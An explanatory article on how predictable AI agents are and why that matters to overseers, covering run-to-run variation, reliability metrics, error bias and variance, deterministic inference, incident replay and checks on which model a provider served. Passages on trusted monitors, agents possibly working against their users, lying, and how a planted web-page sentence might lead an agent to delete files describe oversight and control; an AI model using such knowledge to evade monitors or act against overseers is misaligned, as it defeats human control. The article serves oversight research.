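# Predictability of AI systems as an asset for oversight and control

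## What predictability means and why overseers want it

The predictability of an AI system is how well a given observer can say in advance what the system will do. It matters most for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task on a computer (such as repairing software or rebooking a flight) with little human help. Overseers are the people who check what an AI system does and can stop it, along with the tools they use. Knowing what to expect clearly helps them, but it is less clear whether they should want agents to behave more consistently, because consistency makes an agent easier to check and also better at completing tasks, including harmful ones.

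### How an agent works and why two runs differ

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one.

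Engineers make an agent by connecting a model to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database, through a second program called a harness or scaffold. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, warns that mistakes can compound in this loop because agents change their surroundings as they go. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to end, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions during a run.

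Random token selection is the most obvious reason two runs of the same task differ, but removing it does not guarantee identical runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one is chosen. Tools also add variation. For example, a web page may load in one run and time out in the next.

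Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 runs, averaging about 31 tool calls each, in which coding agents tried to fix real bugs in open-source software. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of the trajectory. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. In one temperature-zero example, an agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites, and two of its runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Every token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it, so a trivial difference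 in phrasing can lead to a different plan.

An erratic agent is one whose behaviour varies widely between runs of the same task, whatever the cause.

### Predictable to whom, and in how much detail

Predictability depends on the level of detail. No one can predict a single throw of a fair die with better than one-in-six accuracy, but anyone can forecast about 167 sixes in a thousand throws and rarely be off by more than 24. Similarly, an overseer may not know which command an agent will type next but still predict correctly, run after run, that it will leave files outside the project alone.

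Who is doing the forecasting matters as well. A pattern that is invisible to a casual user may be plain to an engineer with a year of logs. The formal definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes room for this. It starts from all the forecasting methods that an observer could build within a budget *b* of data, time and computing power; call that family F_b. Each method gives probabilities for the outcome *V* of a task *i* that system *s* performs for user *u*, where the outcome might be "correct" or "safe". A scoring rule S then penalises the forecast according to what actually happened, *v*. The unpredictability Q of the system is the lowest average penalty that any method in the family can reach:

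Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

A biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and each forecast receives a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast probability of heads and the result, counted as 1 or 0. The best possible forecast is 0.7. Its penalty is 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, which averages to 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and forecasts 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25. Knowing the coin's bias therefore lowers the average penalty by 0.04, but further study cannot bring it below 0.21.

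The paper's main illustration is six self-driving systems, A to F, that each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys. A's success depends on how winding the road is and B's on fog, so one fact about the journey is enough to forecast either reasonably well. Forecasting C or D takes both facts. No simple formula based on those facts can predict when E or F will fail. A safety record that reported only the average would rate all six the same, even though a passenger can plan around A's failures but not E's.

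### Properties that are easy to take for predictability

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives exactly the same output, but it can still be hard to predict. Chaotic systems are an example. A pendulum hung from another pendulum obeys fixed equations, but even a tiny error in measuring its starting position grows until the forecast is worthless. Under the formal definition, a deterministic system has zero unpredictability for an observer with unlimited computing power, which no observer has. An engineer could replay a fully deterministic agent's runs exactly and might still have no idea what it would do with a reworded instruction.

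Consistency is how similar a system's behaviour is when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. A stopped clock is perfectly consistent, and perfectly predictable to anyone who knows it has stopped, but it is useless. Similarly, a system that always produces the worst possible outcome scores zero on Q, so the paper proposes weighing predictability against performance. A consistent system can also be unpredictable when a task is new. For example, an agent may do the same odd thing in all ten of its runs, even though nobody expected it before the first.

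Models can also make self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers they repeat every time someone asks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a repeated mistake. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a rock counts as extremely coherent by this measure. Low error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate.

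Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. A car that drives well in clear weather but always fails in fog is not robust, but its owner knows not to drive it in fog. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions in which we can predict that a system will work its "validity envelope". A fragile system with a well-known envelope can be more useful than a more robust one that fails at random.

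Calibration is agreement between the confidence a system states and how often it is right. Suppose that each of the six driving systems announced a 62.5 percent chance of success before every journey. All six would be perfectly calibrated, but the passenger would learn nothing specific to today's trip. The systems would lack discrimination, the ability to attach higher confidence to successes than to failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" for whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, which is narrower than what an outside observer can foresee.

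Goal-directedness may mislead people most, since humans ordinarily predict one another from what they want. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students play a video game about landing a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings, some flown by a human and others by a neural network, and guessed, for money, whether each would succeed. The network had one simple goal, which the students knew from playing the game, and the researchers had adjusted the game so that the network did no better than people.

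Students who knew which kind of pilot they were watching correctly predicted 69.8 percent of the human's successful landings and 61.6 percent of the network's. For failed landings the figures were 65.9 and 54.2 percent, where guessing gives 50. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style: the network tended to steer outside the flags and slide back along the ground, while people tried to steady the ship in the middle and then descend. The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the network. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines perceived predictability as the degree to which users feel able to predict a system. An overseer can feel very able to predict a system and still predict it poorly. The experiment covers one game and one network, and its participants received no feedback between guesses, so practice might well have narrowed the gap.

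### What overseers do with it

An overseer who cannot tell when a system is about to go wrong will usually step in too late. Control of an AI system means being able to stop it, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour, all of which depend on timing. Putting a person in charge helps little if that person cannot anticipate what the system will do, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier work on the false sense of security that such arrangements can create. Older industries have long required predictability. For example, Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

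Overseers of AI agents mostly work from samples. They run an agent on test tasks, count how often it succeeds and read some of the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, increasingly analyses transcripts as well as pass rates, partly because a bug in a test can make an agent look weaker than it is. The more an agent's behaviour varies, the more runs overseers need. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point improvement in a coding agent's success rate, by the usual statistical standards, takes 8 runs of the whole test set if the agent is as steady as the steadiest in their data, and 51 if it is as variable as the most variable.

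Once an agent is in use, nobody can read everything it does, so overseers rely on a monitor, a program or model that reads another system's behaviour and raises an alarm. Some monitors compare new behaviour with a baseline, a description of the agent's normal behaviour. Because a capable model might work against the people using it, overseers may choose a trusted monitor, a model that they judge unlikely to do so and that is usually weaker than the one it watches.

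A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The value of an alarm depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. Overseers can also question the agent itself. If its answer is false, they still have to work out whether it is an honest error or a lie, which is a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and is made in order to be believed.

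### The opposing view

Some people instead see agents' unreliability as a kind of protection. An ambitious harmful plan has many steps, and an agent that often makes mistakes will fail before completing it. If each step carries a 5 percent chance of a mistake that ruins the plan, the agent completes a hundred-step plan about 6 times in 1,000. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it succeeds about 9 times in 10. On this view, engineers who fix unreliability remove an unintended but working safeguard. The blog essay *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) contrasts the first coding agents, which could hardly write a few functions without an error, with current ones that carry out long sequences of commands and can search for security vulnerabilities. The ML Safety Newsletter similarly notes that very primitive agents would score well on tests of security alone, because they are unable to do meaningful harm.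 Sohl-Dickstein (2023) offered theoretical support for the idea with his "hot mess" theory, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. Hägele and colleagues then found that variation accounts for a growing share of models' errors the longer the models reason and act. They expect advanced systems to cause something like industrial accidents, and think the steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

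### The argument in five premises

The case for treating predictability as an asset to oversight runs as follows.

1. Overseers infer what a system is like from samples of its behaviour.
2. The more the system's normal behaviour varies, the more evidence overseers need for the same confidence about it.
3. Monitors are often models too, and their alarms inform overseers only if the monitors are reliable.
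4. Erratic behaviour supplies innocent explanations for dangerous acts.
5. The consistency that engineers can produce helps overseers more than it helps a dangerous agent.

If all five premises hold, it is worth making agents more consistent for the sake of oversight, even though this makes them more capable. Premise 5 is the most disputed. A critic can agree that erratic agents are hard to check but argue that a dangerous agent gains more from consistency than its overseers do.

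## How consistently current agents behave from run to run

Researchers measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs in two main ways. One is to repeat each task and check whether the agent does the same thing again. The other is to look only at the agent's errors and work out how much of the error comes from variation. The two methods can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

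### Twelve metrics of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents by repeating tasks. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their equipment, and identified four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "predictability" narrowly, to mean how well an agent can predict when it is likely to fail. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

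Outcome consistency, the simplest of the twelve metrics, is based only on whether the agent succeeds or fails. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the metric is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half the runs. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)².

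An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.8², or 0.64. This low score is reasonable for someone who needs the agent to do the task correctly eight times in a row, because that will happen only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ is about 0.43). Anyone reusing the formula should take it from the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, because, according to its acknowledgements, four readers spotted a mistake in the calculation as stated in an earlier preprint.

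Two further metrics compare the actions in different runs. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in the next. It took each type of action equally often in both runs, so it gets the full score of 1 for the distribution of its actions. To score their order, Rabanser and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. In this example, two substitutions in four steps give a distance of 0.5, so the score is 0.5. The fourth consistency metric covers resources such as time and money. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request.

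Each of the three robustness metrics divides an agent's accuracy under one kind of disturbance (tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions) by its normal accuracy. To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and scored the ratings for calibration, discrimination and both together. The two safety metrics are the share of tasks without a rule violation and the severity of the violations that occurred. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

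### Two years of models on two benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that agents answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Earlier work had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, so that most of the remaining variation would come from the way the computers ran the model.

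Five runs give only a rough estimate. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0 for outcome consistency, but its measured score will average 0.2 because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail by chance.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's closed environment and fixed tools make consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in what order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". An overseer can therefore rely more on an agent's usual actions than on their usual order.

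Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so may vary more from run to run. But a model that fails every time also counts as consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues think this explains why some models scored higher for consistency on the hardest GAIA tasks.

Newer models' stated confidence did move closer to their real success rates, although even these models remained overconfident on τ-bench. On that benchmark, most models' confidence was about as useful as a random ranking for telling successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and the remaining violations mostly involved charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the violations, so its mistakes affect that result.

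The fall in rule-breaking matters for oversight even though outcomes still varied from run to run, because an agent that books the right flight in only three runs out of five may still verify the customer's identity in all five.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the six self-driving systems did. An agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails the rest has an outcome consistency of 1, while one with a 60 percent chance on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with perfect accuracy is trivially consistent, but no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its temperature-zero setting may make agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use.

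### Agents of late 2026

Newer benchmarks have tested later agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, more than once on the same tasks. The most consistent results come from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which had Astra attempt 50 desktop computer tasks five times each. Astra succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks and in none on the other six. Its outcome consistency was 0.97 by the formula above.

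Astra was less consistent outside the desktop tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage data analysis, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests business workflows, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests programming in codebases new to the agent. The table shows Astra's results on these tests and on the desktop tasks. Some of the counts were calculated from published percentages, and the data analysis row covers one group of 48 tasks.

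| Type of work | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time | Share of solved tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a desktop computer | 5 | 44 | 42 | 95% |
| Data analysis | 3 | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Business workflows | 20 | 360 | 231 | 64% |
| Unfamiliar codebases | 5 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

An agent has more chances to make a mistake in twenty runs than in three, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the desktop and programming tasks both had five runs, and the gap between them is very large, so Astra is consistent on some kinds of work and erratic on others.

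Which models are most consistent also depends on the type of task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time, while Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. Agents could earn partial credit, and the typical standard deviation of scores on the same task was 7.3 points for Astra, 13.6 for Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model. Fable still had the most stable average over the whole benchmark, because good runs on some tasks cancelled out bad runs on others, so comparing only the averages would make the most erratic agent look the steadiest. On the data analysis tasks, however, Fable was among the steadiest, solving 18 tasks at least once and 16 of them every time.

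In the business workflows, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs and Astra in 58.3 percent, but the shares of tasks they completed in all twenty runs were almost the same, at 47.5 and 46.9 percent. If Opus 5 had had a 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 3 tasks in 10,000 all twenty times. Its successes were clearly concentrated in tasks it could do dependably, and its results were mixed on about a third of tasks. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had mixed results on about 42 percent. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of tasks at least once but only 17.6 percent all twenty times.

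Much of what people know about agents comes from single runs, but results can change when a task is repeated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 benchmark tasks and found that results changed on 18 percent of them for the most consistent model and 46 percent for the least consistent. In a wider set of 87 tasks, repeated runs succeeded at least once on 24 tasks but every time on only 12. A benchmark that records one run per task will therefore credit agents with some tasks they can't complete reliably.

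Agents' conclusions also vary from run to run. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes agents that analysed data for evidence that investment returns are predictable. Agents analysed each of 20 artificial datasets, none of which contained such a pattern, three times. With three leading models, all three runs reached the same conclusion for 70 to 85 percent of the datasets, compared with 45 percent for the smaller Qwen3-32B. A reader who saw only one report could not tell that another run might have contradicted it.

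Weak agents can distort these comparisons by failing consistently. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents try to work out and rebuild electronic circuits, two models' scores differed little between runs only because they were close to zero both times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by defining reliability as repeated success, so an agent gets no credit for failing every time. That definition suits customers, who want the work done, but overseers also have reason to track consistent failures, because they can plan around them.

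### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues looked at failures alone. They wanted to know whether AI systems go wrong by steadily doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time, and they used a standard result from statistics to separate the two:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

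Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. The pair (1, 0) represents A, and (0, 1) represents B. An answer's error is the sum of its squared differences from (1, 0), so a correct answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2. A model that answers A in six runs and B in four has an average error of 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.4), which differs from the correct answer by 0.4 in each position, so its squared bias is 0.16 + 0.16, or 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.8, or 0.6.

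The next table compares this model with two others and adds the outcome consistency of each.

| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A six times, B four times | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The model in the last row is more accurate than the one above it, its answers vary less, and its outcome consistency is much higher. But its error-incoherence is also higher, because almost all of its small remaining error comes from occasional slips.

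Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Newer systems have long since overtaken all of them. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and real bugs in open-source software (SWE-bench). The models also answered questionnaires about their own attitudes to matters such as being switched off.

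The researchers collected at least 30 samples for every question, after checking that the overall estimates settle at around that number. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers for each. Some of the variation they measured therefore came from changes in the prompt, whereas consistency in the strict sense requires identical conditions. For the software bugs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempted repair passed, and treated passing all of them as the correct answer. Their main figures use a different measure of error from the one in the example above, but they report that the alternatives gave similar results.

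The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. This held in every setting when the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned, or software tasks by the number of actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was almost the same in the two halves, but the longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence. However, raising the amount of reasoning that a model's settings allow slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

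Model size had no such steady effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, and the results were very noisy. The researchers also trained very small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

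Ensembling, which means combining several answers to the same question, reduced variance as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. In the six-to-four example, averaging four answers at a time would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and leave the squared bias at 0.32, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to about 0.27. Ensembling works for questions but is rarely practical for agents, because an agent that has already sent a refund cannot undo it to repeat the decision and average the results.

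### What the critics dispute

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence", which the original paper and blog post used without the qualifier. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent can't stick to a plan, which would make it ineffective. The paper's measure doesn't imply this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost maximally incoherent in the paper's sense, but it hardly ever makes a mistake and might carry out long plans extremely well. Variation can also be the best policy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors program has to vary its moves, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

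The authors accepted that the word had caused confusion. They changed it to "error-incoherence" in both texts and stated that the measure is separate from how often a model errs and from how consistent its successful runs are. They still defend the measure because they think a powerful model whose rare errors are scattered is better than one whose errors all point the same way, since its bad behaviour is less likely to add up across many copies of the model. Whether random failures are safer than systematic ones is a separate question.

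The critics also thought the paper overstated the effect of model size. Its abstract says that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but the critics counted most of the experiments as showing error-incoherence that stayed level or fell with size. They pointed to Google's Gemma 3 models, where it fell in four of five groups of general knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. They also saw little relevance in the small networks, because the smallest of these missed the target through lack of ability rather than by competently pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. In their blog post, they now describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, which fits the evidence better.

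The link between longer reasoning and less consistent answers has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but a critic has raised another possible explanation. For some questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer one can be made to support any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The experiments cannot rule this out, so they don't show that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic. An overseer can still treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that another run might end differently, because the correlation is enough for that purpose.

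Another limit is that bias is defined only relative to a correct answer. Open-ended versions of the questionnaires had none, so Hägele and colleagues converted the written answers into lists of numbers and measured only how widely they scattered. The scatter mostly grew with the length of the reasoning, but the researchers could not tell how much of it was error. Overseers who suspect that an agent has a goal they don't know about face the same difficulty, because they must specify what they intended in a situation before they can measure how far the agent's behaviour departs from it.

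## Repeating a run exactly and checking which model produced it

Determinism is the strictest form of predictability, because anyone who has seen one run of a deterministic system can predict a repeat with certainty. But it doesn't help them predict the output for an input no one has tried. Engineers now know why language models usually aren't deterministic even at temperature zero, and the overhead of making them deterministic is falling. Determinism helps overseers find the cause of an incident and check which model wrote a text.

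### Why identical requests get different answers

The order of additions can change the result because computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller.

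A graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working at once, but the programs that generate text from a language model rarely add the cores' results in whatever order they finish. Many people assume that they do, and that this is why the order of addition changes between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a counterexample in which a GPU multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and gets exactly the same answer every time.

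The order depends mainly on how busy the server is. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the GPU divides the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two cores and requests that each need the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. With one request, the chip splits the sum to keep both cores busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each core takes whole sums and adds the numbers from left to right. Both methods are deterministic, but their results can differ in the last digits. Users cannot see how many other people are using the server, so the difference looks random to them.

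Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the number of other requests affected the result, but their content never did. He did find one case where a program used by some heavily compressed models added numbers in the order they arrived.

A difference in the last digits usually doesn't change which token the model picks, because the most probable token is much more probable than the second. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the same requests one at a time and then in shared batches. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged quickly after the first mismatch.

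Thinking Machines asked a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

### Fixing the order and paying for it

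He rewrote the GPU programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Runs at temperatures above zero can also be repeated exactly, because computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

Batch-invariant programs are slower because they can't always divide the GPU's work in the fastest way. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines' server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 seconds in an improved one. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24 to 36 percent of throughput in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second, but adding one that had to be deterministic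 forced the whole batch into the slow mode, and the total fell to 415.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, avoids this by generating text in the fast mode and then checking it. The model reprocesses the new tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need determinism. In the eleven-request example, total throughput was 911 tokens per second.

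Another approach keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests. Zhao and colleagues report 15 to 324 percent more throughput with this method than with batch-invariant programs. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, and it took only 5.4 to 6.9 percent longer than the standard software in a test with fairly small models and batches of four.

These methods guarantee identical output only on the same type of hardware with the same software. Cankaya found that one major update to NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. Overseers who want to recompute a run a year later must therefore keep the old hardware and software as well as the old model.

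Gond and colleagues expect operators to request determinism only for certain jobs, such as safety audits. That works for planned tests, but incidents usually start in ordinary use, when nobody has requested determinism, so investigators need a record of what happened.

### Replaying an incident

Running an agent again after a failure rarely reproduces the failure. *Chronicle* (2026) lists several reasons besides the model's own variation: tools read information that has changed since, and a step that ran once may run three times because of retries. Engineers can avoid these problems by saving every model response and tool result during the original run. In the replay, the software returns them instead of calling the model or the tools again.

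*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for such a replay to be valid:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
2. The program around the model is deterministic.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The replay software checks that each request matches the original before it returns the saved response.

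A run can be replayed from its record even if the model isn't deterministic. *Chronicle* tested this on six recorded failures, and each replayed identically all 20 times. Engineers can also run new code at chosen points and take everything else from the record. For example, if an agent refunded a customer twice, they can add a rule against second refunds and check whether it would have stopped that one.

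Finding out why the agent made the mistake is harder, because investigators have to change something and see whether the outcome changes. The record is useful only up to that change. After it, the model has to produce new responses, and variation in those responses can again affect the outcome.

Suppose an agent deleted the wrong file after reading a web page, and an investigator suspects one sentence on the page. The investigator restores the moment just before the agent read the page, removes the sentence and lets the agent continue, and this time it doesn't delete the file. If the agent deletes the file in only 3 out of 10 runs with the sentence left in, this result is weak evidence, and the investigator must run both versions many times and compare the rates. If the model is deterministic, the agent always deletes the file when the page is unchanged, so removing the sentence must have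 made the difference.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats models on shared servers as unpredictable for this reason and measures how often their replayed actions match the originals. A model run locally with a fixed seed, one request at a time, repeated itself exactly.

Even then, the sentence may not be the cause in any useful sense. A model that repeats itself exactly can still behave very differently when one word of the input changes, so removing an irrelevant sentence might also have prevented the deletion. The investigator can test this by making several harmless edits elsewhere on the page, whereas repeating the same deterministic run would add no evidence. If the agent still deletes the file after each of those edits, and stops only when the suspect sentence is removed, there is much stronger evidence that the sentence caused the deletion.

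In these experiments, a change may lead the agent to open a file or query a database that it never touched in the original run. The record won't contain the result, so investigators also need a working copy of the agent's environment as it was at that point in the run.

It can be difficult to tell whether a replay has restored everything correctly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of reconstructing failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. One method reproduced the original text exactly far more often than the other, but most of the difference disappeared when the comparison used the final database state and the task result. A mismatch in the text therefore doesn't prove that a replay has failed. A replay that matches may still be wrong, because a later step may depend on something that nobody compared.

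### Checking which model produced an output

Overseers' tests of a model are useful only if people are using that same model. Companies often rent models from a provider and see only the text that comes back. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes that a provider could make without telling them, such as switching to a smaller model, cutting the amount of reasoning, or quantizing the model (storing its numbers with fewer digits). Mistakes have similar effects. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

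If models were fully deterministic in practice, a verifier could run the same request on a trusted copy and compare the two texts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that works despite rounding differences. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier share a seed, they add the same random numbers, so their totals should be almost identical.

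The verifier feeds the request and the provider's answer into the trusted copy and computes the totals at each position. Suppose that at one position the totals are 9.02 for "Queens", 9.00 for "New" and 4.00 for "Paris". The gap from the highest total is zero if the provider's text has "Queens", 0.02 if it has "New" and 5.02 if it has "Paris". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02 but is very unlikely to produce one of 5.02. The verifier caps the largest gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on different GPUs and setups and measured the harmless gaps. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

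The next table shows how well the check worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest to check of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that text from an altered setup scores worse than text from a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cache is the model's working memory of the text so far.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
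|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Larger changes show up within a few hundred tokens, but the small rise in temperature is hard to detect even after 10,000. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The results are also weaker if the verifier can tolerate very few false alarms. With a false alarm rate below 1 percent, the equivalent figure for the 8-bit cache at 1,000 tokens falls from 0.98 to 0.72.

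A second version of the check compares the model's internal values, which the provider saves in compressed form. It detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens. However, it verifies only the model's calculations, not whether the software picked the tokens correctly.

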